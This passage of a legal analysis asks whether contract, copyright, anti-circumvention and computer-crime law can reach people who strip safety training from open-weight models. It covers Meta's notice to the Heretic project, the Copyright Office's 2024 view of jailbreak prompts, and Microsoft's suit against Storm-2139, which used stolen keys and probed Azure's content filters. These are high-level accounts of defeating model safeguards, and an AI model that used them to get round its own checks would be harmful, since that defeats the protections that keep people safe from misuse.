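A contract normally binds only the people who made it, a rule lawyers call privity, while copyright binds everyone. If Meta owned a copyright in its weights, a stranger who copied them would need permission even if they had never seen the licence. Without a copyright, Meta has to show that it has an agreement with each person it wants to sue.

Models stripped of safety training often pass through several people, because those who repackage them are mostly not those who stripped them. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Someone who downloads such a copy has not clicked to accept Meta's terms and may not know they exist.

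Some licences try to bind people who get the model from a distributor. Llama's licence requires distributors to pass on a copy of the agreement. RAIL licences and Gemma's older terms require distributors to include the use restrictions in their own agreements with recipients. A distributor who doesn't do this breaches the contract, but the recipient still hasn't agreed to anything. American courts have occasionally enforced restrictions against later owners of a physical object or a copy of software, but Henderson and Lemley say that courts dislike doing so, and that a restriction may have nothing to attach to if the weights aren't protected by copyright.

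### The same conduct under two licences

Suppose someone accepts Meta's licence, downloads Llama 4 in Ohio, removes its safety training and uploads the result without the licence file. A second person compresses that copy and posts it on another site. A third person downloads the compressed version and uses it to write scam messages.

Meta has a fairly good contract claim against the modifier, who clicked to accept a clause that covers removing safety training and then broke it. The claim could still fail on pre-emption, and the most Meta can realistically expect is an order to take the model down. The person who compressed the model and the scammer may have agreed to nothing, unless Meta can show that they knew its terms. If copyright protected the weights, Meta could sue all three for copying without permission, though to sue the modifier it would first have to terminate the modifier's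 licence or show that the ban on removing safety training was a condition of it.

Alibaba releases some of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to remove a model's safety training and publish the result. The modifier must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. If they don't, and if copyright protects the weights, Alibaba could rely on Jacobsen v. Katzer, where the court treated much the same duties as conditions. But the modifier could fix the breach by adding a few lines of text, and the model would still lack its safety training. Someone who compresses the modified model has the same permission. A scammer who uses it breaks no term of the licence, and Alibaba's separate usage policy is unlikely to help because nothing in the download mentions it. An MIT licence would give the same result with fewer duties.

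A model's licence label can also be more permissive than the terms that apply to it. DeepSeek made some smaller models by training other companies' models on its own model's answers. It released them under an MIT licence, but Chae and colleagues note that the original models' terms apply as well. Someone who modifies a model built from Llama may therefore still be subject to Meta's licence, even if the model is labelled "MIT".

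### Claims against toolmakers

A toolmaker who tests software for removing safety training on Llama has probably accepted Meta's terms to get the model, and those terms also forbid facilitating the removal of safety measures. If the toolmaker has never used Llama, the contract does not bind them, and Meta has to argue that they are responsible for what the tool's users do.

Meta could sue the toolmaker for interference with contract. In California it would have to prove that the toolmaker knew about the contract and acted deliberately to cause a breach, that a breach followed, and that Meta suffered loss. Blizzard made this claim against MDY, the seller of Glider. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law did not pre-empt the claim but sent it back to the lower court because the parties disputed important facts. MDY was an easier target than Heretic's author because Glider worked with only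 one game, and the game's owner, Blizzard, banned it. Heretic works on many models, and most leading models have licences that permit users to remove safety training, so publishing it doesn't show an intention to make people break Meta's contract. Instructions written specifically for Llama would be better evidence of that intention. Proving loss would remain difficult.

The other possible claim is contributory infringement, which makes one person liable for another's copyright infringement. It requires that users infringe, so the weights must be protected by copyright and the stripping must go beyond the licence. The Supreme Court made the claim even harder to win in Cox v. Sony (2026), where record companies had sued an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were sharing pirated music. The Court held that knowledge was not enough. A provider must intend infringement, which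 the copyright owner can show only if the provider encouraged it or offered a service tailored to it. A general stripping tool with so many permitted uses is hardly tailored to infringement, and a warning letter that only informs the toolmaker about infringing users would prove knowledge, not intent.

People who make tools for removing safety training take a greater legal risk if they also publish models altered this way. The model's developer can then sue them for their own copying or breach, without having to link them to copying or breach by someone else.

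### Meta's notice to the Heretic project

In May 2026 the Heretic project announced in a Reddit statement signed "p-e-w, Chief Heretic" that Meta had sent it a legal notice. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the project said the notice had come electronically from a services provider that represents Meta. The project said it was "recanting" its derivatives of Llama and had removed them from every weight repository it controlled. AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* describes the removal as compliance with Meta's demands. The notice is not public, so its exact demands are unknown.

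The software stayed available. The project announced a copy on Codeberg, a code-hosting site based in Germany, and promised more copies. In an undated post about its infrastructure, which does not mention Meta, the Heretic Project lists its main code repository on GitHub and the Codeberg copy, and says that its models are still mostly on Hugging Face. It has also put its releases on IPFS, a network where many people can store and share the same file. Each release is only 200 to 300 kilobytes, so it is easy to keep a copy. The removals covered only repositories that the project controlled, not any Llama derivatives that other people had made and posted.

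AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports that the legal claims were not fully disclosed, and suggests that they probably concerned the Llama licence. Meta may also have relied on copyright, as it did in its 2023 notice to GitHub, which asked for action against the account holder and reserved Meta's other rights. It might also have used trademark law, which protects the name "Llama" whatever the legal status of the weights. Meta's licence requires many derivatives to carry that name but allows its use only for that purpose. A modifier could easily escape a trademark claim by renaming the model, but that might breach the licence again.

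Two years earlier, Henderson and Lemley had found that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its model's use terms. Developers had obvious opportunities to do so, since people were using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, but the San Francisco City Attorney brought the suit against website operators over such images. The notice to Heretic shows that Meta will now object directly to a well-known modifier, but the project complied, so no judge had to decide whether the objection was sound.

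Meta has reason to avoid that decision. Like X, it has relied on its terms of use to sue companies that collect data from its social networks. If it lost a Llama case on pre-emption, the companies that scrape Facebook would cite the ruling. Meta would also be an awkward claimant because authors accuse it of taking their work to train the same models, as the Heretic project has pointed out.

### Arguments for and against use terms

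The best argument for use terms is that they can work without a court judgment. Companies have lawyers who read licences, and most would rather choose another model than risk a dispute with Meta. Henderson and Lemley accept that even unenforceable terms may have this effect, and they cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel bound by contracts that a court would not uphold. The terms also give a developer a simple reason to request a removal, and Heretic's compliance is evidence that a request can be enough. A private contract can also forbid things that the American government can't, such as some hate speech, because the First Amendment restricts only the state.

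A restrictive licence deters only people who want to use the model it covers. The Heretic project taunted Meta in response by noting that 168 models from 23 competitors ranked above Llama on a public leaderboard, but the commercial point was fair. A company that wants to sell access to a model with its safety training removed can choose one with a permissive licence and avoid a contractual dispute.

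Terms of use can also give policymakers false assurance. When a US government agency asked about the risks of open models in 2024, Meta cited its Llama 2 use policy as one of its precautions. California's AI Transparency Act also relies on licences. Covered developers must require licensees to preserve the system's ability to mark AI-generated content, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that someone has disabled it. If copyright does not protect model weights, a person who loses the licence can keep using the model, and the developer has only a contract claim of doubtful value.

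The harm to research is easier to see. Meta's ban on removing safety measures has no exception for people who do so to test them. Henderson and Lemley report that researchers have asked for legal protection because such terms discourage them, and that the image generator company Midjourney dropped a threatening clause from its terms after researchers complained. A contract is also easiest to enforce against a defendant like a university laboratory, which downloads the model from the official page, accepts the terms under its own name and publishes what it did.

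## Anti-circumvention law

Copyright and contract claims are hard to use against a toolmaker who never copies anyone's model, but anti-circumvention law bans certain tools themselves. The US version is section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 to protect the digital locks on films, music and software. If safety training counted as such a lock, publishing a program like Heretic could be unlawful even if none of its users infringed copyright. Safety training on an ordinary open-weight model almost certainly doesn't count, mainly because a model's refusals don't restrict access to its weights.

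### What section 1201 bans

Section 1201(a)(1) forbids circumventing an access control, a technical measure that stops people from reaching a copyrighted work without the owner's authority. Section 1201(a)(2) forbids trafficking in tools for doing so. Section 1201(b) forbids trafficking in tools that defeat copy controls, which restrict copying or another of the owner's exclusive rights. Congress did not ban the act of bypassing a copy control, but what someone does afterwards may infringe copyright, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026) notes.

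Under the statute, which the U.S. Copyright Office reproduces in *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, trafficking includes making a technology, product, service or component, or offering it to the public, so free software can qualify. The claimant must show that the tool's primary purpose is circumvention, that it has little other commercially significant use, or that the defendant markets it for circumvention.

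Most arguments about safety training depend on two definitions. To circumvent a measure is to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" it without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" to a work if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access. A password is the standard example.

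The remedies would suit a developer that gives its model away and can't prove a financial loss. Anyone injured by a violation may sue for a court order to stop it, and can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device, offer or service. If a court counted every copy of a tool, 10,000 copies would normally cost the toolmaker at least $2 million. The court may reduce the award if the defendant had no reason to know of the violation. A violation is a crime only if the person acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000. Hobbyists who give their tools away would usually escape prosecution, but a company that charged for removing safety training might not.

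### Whether refusals control access to a work

Section 1201 protects only locks on copyrighted works, and copyright probably doesn't cover weights. A developer could point to the human-written documentation and sample code that come with a model, but safety training doesn't lock those files, which anyone can open without querying the model. The answers a model refuses to give are also poor candidates for protection, because they don't exist until the model generates them and they have no human author.

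Even if a court found a copyright in the weights, Lexmark v. Static Control (2004) would be an obstacle for the developer. Lexmark's printers worked only with toner cartridges whose chip completed a secret exchange of codes with the printer. Static Control sold chips that imitated the exchange, and Lexmark argued that they circumvented a lock on the program that ran the printer. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because anyone who bought the printer could read that program from its memory. It compared the code exchange to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door is open.

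People who download an open-weight model can likewise read, copy and run every weight before they remove anything. Even when the model refuses a request, it is running normally and using its weights to produce the refusal. A developer might argue that refusals still block one use of the weights, which is answering dangerous questions. Lexmark had a stronger version of that argument, since its printer would not print at all without the exchange of codes, and it still lost.

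A defendant would gain little by arguing that safety training is easy to remove. In Universal v. Reimerdes (2000), a New York court rejected the argument that the encryption on DVDs was too weak to count as effective, so a measure that can be broken quickly may still qualify. But nothing in the model matches the statute's description of an access control, because a permitted user has no password or authorised procedure for getting past the refusals.

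A December 2025 ruling by a federal judge in New York supports this reading. The publisher Ziff Davis had accused OpenAI of ignoring its robots.txt files when collecting web pages. Site owners use these files to request that automated programs stay away from parts of a site. The judge held that such a file doesn't control access, any more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. A model's refusal does more than a sign, because the user doesn't get that answer, but it doesn't keep the user away from the weights either.

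Songwriters and novelists might have a slightly better theory than developers. If a developer has trained its model to refuse requests for song lyrics, the refusals limit the copying of songs that the model has memorised. Such refusals resemble a copy control under section 1201(b), whose definition doesn't mention a key or access. The copyrighted work would be the song, so it wouldn't matter who owned the weights. But a songwriter suing a toolmaker would still have to show that defeating this protection was the tool's main purpose or main commercial use, or that the tool was marketed for it. A tool that removes all kinds of refusals, most of them unrelated to copyright, fits that test poorly.

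### Removal, authority and the people involved

One element would be easy for the developer to prove. Stripping safety training alters the weights so that the model no longer refuses, which fits the ordinary meaning of "remove" and "impair".

The removal must also be without the copyright owner's authority, so the licences matter here too. Most leading models have permissive licences, and a developer that lets anyone modify the weights can hardly claim that a modifier lacked its authority. Meta is better placed because its Llama 4 policy forbids removing safety measures. However, permission to use a work doesn't always include permission to bypass the measures protecting it. In Universal v. Corley (2001), the appeal from Reimerdes, the Second Circuit rejected the argument that buying a DVD gives the buyer authority to decrypt it.

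Corley also shows that the trafficking ban can directly reach people who make circumvention tools and people who pass them on. Eric Corley ran a hacker magazine whose website posted DeCSS, a DVD-decryption program he had not written, and linked to other copies. The court accepted that computer code is speech, but upheld an order against both the posting and the linking because the ban was aimed at what the code did. If safety training were an access control, Heretic's author would face the same kind of claim, and so might a site that hosted the program.

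Anti-circumvention law would mostly not apply to people who distribute finished models, because a stripped model doesn't help anyone remove safety training from another copy. Someone who published only a file of changes for users to apply to their own copies of Llama would avoid distributing Meta's weights but would be more exposed to liability, because the file would be a component for removing the safety training. An end user who downloaded a stripped model and used it to write scam messages would not have circumvented anything.

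A neighbouring provision, section 1202, might apply to some distributors. It forbids removing copyright management information, which includes the owner's name and the terms of use. People often re-upload models without the licence. Statutory damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. The claimant must show that the distributor removed the information intentionally, and knew or had reason to know that this would help or hide infringement. The information must also belong to a copyrighted work. It is again doubtful that a file of weights alone qualifies, but a developer could rely on its documentation if the distributor had copied that too.

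### Whether the claimant must show a link to infringement

American appeals courts disagree about whether a claim over an access control must have some connection to copyright infringement. In Chamberlain v. Skylink (2004), the maker of a garage door opener sued a company that sold a universal remote. The opener's software checked for a constantly changing code, and Skylink's remote bypassed the check. The Federal Circuit held that section 1201 forbids only access that has a reasonable relationship to the rights copyright protects. Homeowners were entitled to use the software in an opener they had bought, so Skylink had not helped anyone infringe. The court feared that otherwise any manufacturer could outlaw its rivals' accessories by adding a little software and a trivial lock to a product.

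The Ninth Circuit refused to follow Chamberlain in MDY v. Blizzard, a 2010 case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically. The court compared the wording of the two trafficking bans. Section 1201(b) concerns measures that protect "a right of a copyright owner", whereas section 1201(a) mentions only access to a protected work. The court concluded that Congress had created a separate right against circumvention. MDY was therefore liable for helping players evade Warden, Blizzard's software for detecting such programs, even though the players infringed no copyright by using MDY's program.

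The Lexmark majority left the matter unresolved because it could decide the case on access alone. Judge Gilbert Merritt wrote separately that a claimant should have to show that the defendant's purpose was piracy.

Chamberlain's reading makes more sense of a statute that expressly preserves fair use and other defences to infringement, though MDY's is closer to the statute's wording. The choice matters a good deal in principle for stripping, because a person who strips an Apache-licensed model, or who strips any model in order to write ransomware, isn't committing the kind of wrong that copyright exists to prevent. Chamberlain would therefore be a serious obstacle to an anti-circumvention claim. Meta's licence sends disputes to California, where MDY applies and Meta would not have to prove infringement.

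But MDY also contains the passage that most damages a claim over open weights. The Ninth Circuit found that Warden controlled access only to the live game world, which players reached through Blizzard's servers. It didn't control access to the program code or the individual images and sounds, because players had those on their own hard drives and could open them without encountering Warden. Downloaded weights are like the files on the hard drive. A hosted model is closer to the live game world, and Microsoft's 2024 suit over stolen keys to hosted models included a section 1201 claim.

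### The 2024 rulemaking on AI research

The Copyright Office has come closest to giving an official view of safety training. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can temporarily exempt particular uses from the ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, then asked for a wider exemption covering research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, supported enabling such research. Film, music and DVD-licensing groups opposed the exemption. Two of the DVD groups argued that bypassing a model's guardrails gives a person no additional access to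 the copyrighted work.

The Register of Copyrights advised against the proposed exemption for AI security research in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The Librarian of Congress accepted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a judgment on the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

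The Register reasoned partly that researchers mostly feared AI companies would close their accounts, which an exemption from section 1201 couldn't prevent. She also found that the researchers' methods probably weren't circumvention. A banned researcher who opens another account supplies valid login details, and most district courts have held that doing so without permission isn't circumvention. A researcher who spaces out requests to stay under a rate limit is complying with the limit.

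She took the same view of jailbreak prompts, requests worded to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. Nothing in the record showed that a system handles them differently from other prompts, or that they disable anything. In one example, a chatbot refused to answer a question about malware, then answered it as part of a role-play. The user had defeated the safeguard's purpose without altering the safeguard.

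The Register considered three kinds of safeguards: separate filters, hidden instructions added to a user's prompt, and "alignment training", which includes safety training. She found that none of them effectively controls access to a work, because a user doesn't need to apply any information, process or treatment to gain access. A "near infinite variety" of prompts gets through and produces an answer.

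Participants in the rulemaking welcomed the reasoning but wanted clearer protection for researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wrote that researchers threatened with a section 1201 claim over these methods may now have grounds to call the threat bogus, but still lack a clear safe harbour. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, said in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the ruling still left researchers in a legal grey area at times.

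### Whether the reasoning applies to edited weights

The Register confined her main analysis to hosted systems. The researchers had cited work on open models, including Meta's Llama 2, but no instance in which section 1201 had hindered that work. According to one paper they relied on, independent researchers favoured Meta's models because nobody can close the account of a person who runs a model locally. Her point about closed accounts therefore has no bearing on stripping safety training from open-weight models.

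The Register's finding about jailbreak prompts doesn't carry over to stripping either. She found that clever prompts "avoid the intent" of a safeguard without impairing it. A jailbreak leaves the safety training in place, and the next user meets the same refusals, but a modifier who strips out that training changes the model itself.

Her finding that safety training isn't an access control does apply to open-weight models, and more strongly. She doubted whether users of a hosted system ever reach the model, since other programs may sit between them and it. A person who has downloaded the weights already has everything the supposed access control is meant to protect.

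The U.S. Copyright Office also briefly considered fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on chosen data, which is one way to remove safety training. The Register wrote that a section 1201 claim based on fine-tuning would face "several challenges", and that safety training was unlikely to be an effective control. As a further reason, she cited a study in the record showing that fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can unintentionally erode a model's refusals. This weakens a developer's argument that the training is a lock, but it is less decisive than the lack of a key, because a lock can be fragile and still count as one.

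The Register's analysis is the best available guide, but it isn't a court ruling. She was advising on an exemption, called parts of the record thin, and gave fine-tuning a single paragraph. A court could disagree with her, but it is hard to see what reason it could give that would also overcome Lexmark and MDY.

### The next round

The next three-year round of exemptions has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office announced on 28 October 2026 that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. It sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

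*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) names six of the ten classes. These six cover captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, repair and two video game topics, and none concerns safety research on AI models. Gayed also reports that the Office intends to renew the exemption for good-faith security research. That would help someone who bypasses a lock to look for security flaws, but the exemption might not cover a study of bias or terrorist misuse.

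This process offers toolmakers little protection. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on the act of circumvention, but the U.S. Copyright Office explains that only Congress can add exemptions to the bans on trafficking in circumvention tools. If a court ever treated safety training as an access control, an exemption could protect a researcher who removed it from a model but leave whoever wrote the software liable.

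### European and British rules

EU law looks broader at first. Article 6 of the Information Society Directive of 2001 protects any effective measure designed to prevent or restrict acts that the copyright owner hasn't authorised. It bans circumvention by anyone who knew or should have known what they were doing, and it bans commercial dealing in circumvention tools. A measure counts as effective if the owner uses it to control the use of a work, for example through encryption or copy control. "Use" is broader than "access", and a developer could argue that refusals restrict the use of its model.

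The EU's Court of Justice ruled out most of that argument in Nintendo v. PC Box (2014). Nintendo had designed its consoles to run only games carrying a matching code, and PC Box sold devices that let them run other software. The court held that the directive protects measures only against acts that need the copyright owner's permission, such as copying. It also told national courts to consider whether a less restrictive measure would have worked and how people used the devices. European law therefore requires a link to infringement, while American courts disagree about whether theirs does. Getting a model to answer a question about explosives isn't an act that needs the copyright owner's permission, so training the model to refuse doesn't protect copyright.

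Measures that protect computer programs come under Article 7 of the Software Directive, not Article 6. Article 7 is narrower. It covers people who put into circulation, or hold for commercial purposes, a means whose "sole intended purpose" is to help others remove or bypass, without authority, a technical device that protects a program. It doesn't forbid circumvention itself. General software for training models is safe because it has many other purposes. Heretic has essentially one purpose, so its author couldn't use that defence. The author could better argue that safety training protects the public from misuse, and perhaps the developer's reputation, but doesn't protect the program from copying or alteration.

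A developer might drop the lock argument and claim that changing a program's behaviour itself infringes copyright. Sony v. Datel (2024) limits that claim. Datel sold software that gave players of a PlayStation racing game unlimited speed boosts. The software changed values that the running game stored in the console's memory, but not the game's code. The Court of Justice held that the Software Directive doesn't protect the content of such temporary values, at least where they can't be used to reproduce the program.

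Stripping is different because it alters the stored weights, and doing so would need permission if a court regarded the weights as a protected program. However, someone could suppress a model's refusals only while it runs, by altering the temporary values it calculates without changing the file. That is much closer to what Datel did, so the ruling would favour the person who interfered with the model, even if the developer owned a copyright in the weights.

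The United Kingdom's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 makes the same division between programs and other works. Section 296, which covers programs, applies to people who deal in circumvention tools and, unlike the American statute, expressly mentions publishing information intended to help people circumvent. But the defendant must know or have reason to believe that someone will use the tool or information to make infringing copies. Someone who publishes a guide to removing safety training from an Apache-licensed model could readily answer that the licence permits the copies.

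For works other than programs, sections 296ZA to 296ZF implement the EU rules and make some dealings in circumvention tools a crime. In R v. Higgs (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Neil Higgs, who sold chips that let games consoles play pirated discs. It held that the sections cover only measures that physically prevent infringement, not those that discourage it by making pirated games useless. Later cases made such prosecutions easier by recognising that playing a pirated game also copies parts of it, but safety training doesn't even discourage copying. Sony v. Datel was decided after Britain left the EU, so British courts may consider it but needn't follow it.

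### Designs that would strengthen a claim

A developer could use encryption to get the protection of anti-circumvention law. It would publish the encrypted weights and give each approved user a key, and the program running the model would decrypt the weights as needed. This fits the American definition, because users must apply information (the key) with the owner's authority, and the EU directive lists encryption as an example. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law thinks section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security.

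The key would have to do more than open the file, because an approved user could unlock the weights, save an unlocked copy and edit that. Most district courts don't regard using valid credentials as circumvention, so the developer might be left with only a contract claim. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep the unlocked weights inside protected software or hardware, so that nobody could edit them without breaking in. Even then, the first person to break in could post an unlocked copy, and anyone who downloaded it and removed the safety training would not be bypassing a lock.

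Encrypting model weights does not give them copyright protection, and section 1201 does not cover a lock on uncopyrighted weights, however strong the lock is. The developer could bundle the weights with a copyrighted program written by its staff and claim that the lock protects the program. A court that followed Chamberlain v. Skylink, a case about garage door openers, would probably reject this claim, because that decision requires the circumvention to be reasonably related to copyright infringement.

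A model released this way would no longer be open-weight in the ordinary sense. Users couldn't inspect the weights or adapt them freely, and the developer could refuse or withdraw a key. Users would lose much of what draws people to open models, including private use without anyone's permission. A developer willing to impose these restrictions would have better control if it kept the model on its own servers.

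With tamper resistance, a developer could still let everyone read and run the weights, but attempts to alter them would fail or ruin the model. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to make altered versions, so the design might count as a measure protecting that right under section 1201(b), without the developer having to show that it controls access. The developer could then challenge tools made to defeat it. The developer would still need a copyright in the weights, a licence that withheld permission to alter them, and a method that reliably resists alteration. Researchers have not yet produced such a method.

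## Computer-crime laws

Computer-crime laws don't depend on copyright, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone owns a model's weights. These laws prohibit getting into a computer without permission and making or supplying tools for that purpose. The access offences almost never apply to someone who removes the safety training from a model they have downloaded. The tool offences may apply to some people who distribute such models, depending on what they intended and how they advertised the models.

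### Access without authorisation

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in Van Buren v. United States. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database for work, but his department banned personal searches. The Court held, six to three, that he had not broken the Act. A person who is allowed to obtain information for some purposes doesn't commit this crime by obtaining it for others, as the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains.

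Justice Barrett called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry" (quoted in the Disruptive Competition Project's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*). A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular area within it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021), the test applies both to outsiders with no permission and to insiders who enter areas closed to them.

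The Court feared that the government's reading would make millions of people criminals for breaking computer-use policies. A customer who asks a hosted model for something that the terms forbid is in much the same position as Van Buren. But Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the Court did not decide how a person must get around a gate, or whether contracts, as well as technical barriers, can be gates. A prosecutor could still argue that a hosted model's content filter is a gate.

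### Altering a file on one's own computer

This uncertainty matters little for open weights, because modifiers usually work on a computer that they own or rent and are allowed to access every part of it. Meta's licence restricts what they do with Llama, but it doesn't affect who may use their computers.

The official text of the CFAA on GovInfo also makes it an offence to knowingly transmit a program, code or command and so intentionally cause damage "without authorization" to a protected computer. The Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a program, and a developer could argue that removing safety training impairs a model in this way. Authorisation is again the difficulty, because modifiers can authorise changes to files on their own machines.

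British computer-crime law also fails to reach a person who modifies published weights on their own computer. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers a person who makes a computer perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The Court of Appeal held in 1992 that the offence needs only one computer, so a modifier who works on a single machine could still commit it. But access is unauthorised only if the person neither controls it nor has consent from someone who does. A developer that publishes weights has consented to people opening them, and a modifier who breaks a licence term about later changes is unlikely to know that the access was unauthorised. Under section 3, which covers impairing a computer or its data, authorisation depends on who is responsible for the computer, and here that is the modifier.

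Access offences apply when someone breaks into a laboratory to take unreleased weights, removes a model's safety training on a hacked cloud account, or secretly replaces the model on a company's server with a copy that lacks safety training. In each case the crime is the intrusion, which would be just as serious if the model's safety training were intact.

### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

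Microsoft has used the CFAA against people who bypassed the safeguards of a hosted model. In late July 2024 it found that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. An API key is a code that a customer's software sends with each request to prove it has permission. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants stole keys from several customers and built a service on them. A program called de3u let users request pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, through a simple screen. A relay server forwarded the requests to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service with the stolen keys.

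The group also tried to get around the safeguards in Microsoft's service, which rewrites some prompts and blocks others. The complaint says de3u was designed to prevent the rewriting and to report when the service had rejected a prompt, which helped the group work out how to get past the filters. It also says the group produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

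Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. In February 2025 it named four of them: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, providers and users, which roughly match toolmakers, distributors and end users. Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

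The complaint makes seven claims. One is under the CFAA, and two are under anti-circumvention law, for circumvention and trafficking. The others are a trademark claim, a racketeering claim based on fraud, and two claims under Virginia law, for interfering with Microsoft's computers and with its customer contracts.

An access offence depends little on what people do with a model. Microsoft's CFAA claim includes three users who, by its own account, did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules, because entering with a stolen key was enough. The claim leaves out Yuen, whom Microsoft accuses of building a version of the relay for Google's cloud. Microsoft names him in the trafficking and racketeering claims instead, presumably because it could not say that he had entered its own computers.

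Microsoft based its anti-circumvention claims on copyright in the Azure software, including its filtering software, which avoided the question of who owns model weights. The main access control it relied on was the system of keys. It sought statutory damages for at least 2,500 violations under each claim, which would total $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim. A defendant contesting these claims could have relied on the district-court rulings that using valid credentials isn't circumvention.

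None of the defendants seems to have put that argument to the court. The judge issued a restraining order and a preliminary injunction, and let Microsoft seize a website that the company considered instrumental to the scheme. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft said the next month that it was preparing criminal referrals. Its list of operations, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, records the seizure but no arrest or final judgment, though it reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two unrelated cases. The suit is therefore good evidence that a company can quickly shut down a service of this kind, but it does little to show that Microsoft's legal theories are right.

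### The same pictures from an open model

If one of these users had instead downloaded an open-weight image model, removed its safeguards and made the same pictures at home, almost none of Microsoft's case would apply, though the people in the pictures would be no better off. The user would not have stolen a key or entered anyone else's computer. The developer could not show the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires in most civil claims. Microsoft met that requirement with the cost of its investigation and the value of the services taken. The fraud allegation would also fail, because it rested on using up credit that paying customers had bought, and open weights are usually free. The trademark claim also depended on the hosted service, which had written Microsoft's name into each picture's metadata.

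The remedy would also be much less useful against a stripped model. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* explains that Microsoft's suits against malware target the domain names and internet addresses that criminals use to control it, which a court can order someone to hand over. A stripped model on a laptop has no such address. Henderson and Lemley likewise expect the CFAA to offer developers only limited recourse.

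### Offences of supplying tools

Many countries also punish people who make or supply tools for computer crime, even if they never break into anything themselves. Much of this law follows the Budapest Convention of 2001, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime that the United States and the United Kingdom have both joined. The treaty and an EU directive require states to pass criminal laws, and prosecutors bring charges under national provisions such as section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act and section 202c of the German Criminal Code.

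| Law | What it covers | State of mind | Dual-use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | A program designed or adapted primarily for a hacking offence | Intent that someone use it for such an offence | Usually outside; the text also protects authorised testing |
| EU Directive 2013/40, Article 7 | The same | The same | A recital requires direct intent, to protect tools made for legitimate purposes |
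| German Criminal Code, section 202c | A program whose purpose is to spy on or intercept data | Intent to prepare such an offence; accepting that one may follow is generally enough | Outside if the program is merely suitable for crime |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any article, including a program or data | Intent that it be used for a computer-misuse offence or, for suppliers, belief that this is likely | No exemption |

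British law is the broadest of the four. Section 3A covers data as well as programs, so a court would not have to decide whether weights count as a "program", as it might under the German or EU rules. A supplier who believes that someone will probably use an article to commit an offence can be guilty, even if the supplier doesn't want that to happen and the article wasn't designed for crime. Security professionals objected to this because they routinely publish tools that criminals also use. The Crown Prosecution Service partly addresses the objection in its guidance, where it tells prosecutors to consider whether the maker developed the article for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and whether it has wide lawful use. However, the guidance can change and does not give defendants a legal defence.

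Germany's parliament passed section 202c in 2007, and a security company's managing director, a lecturer and a computer user challenged it. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaints in 2009 because the section did not put them at risk of prosecution. The court held that the section covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of committing the listed offences, and only if that intention is outwardly visible. A maker's advertising could show this intention if it plainly promoted illegal use.

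### The nearest American offences

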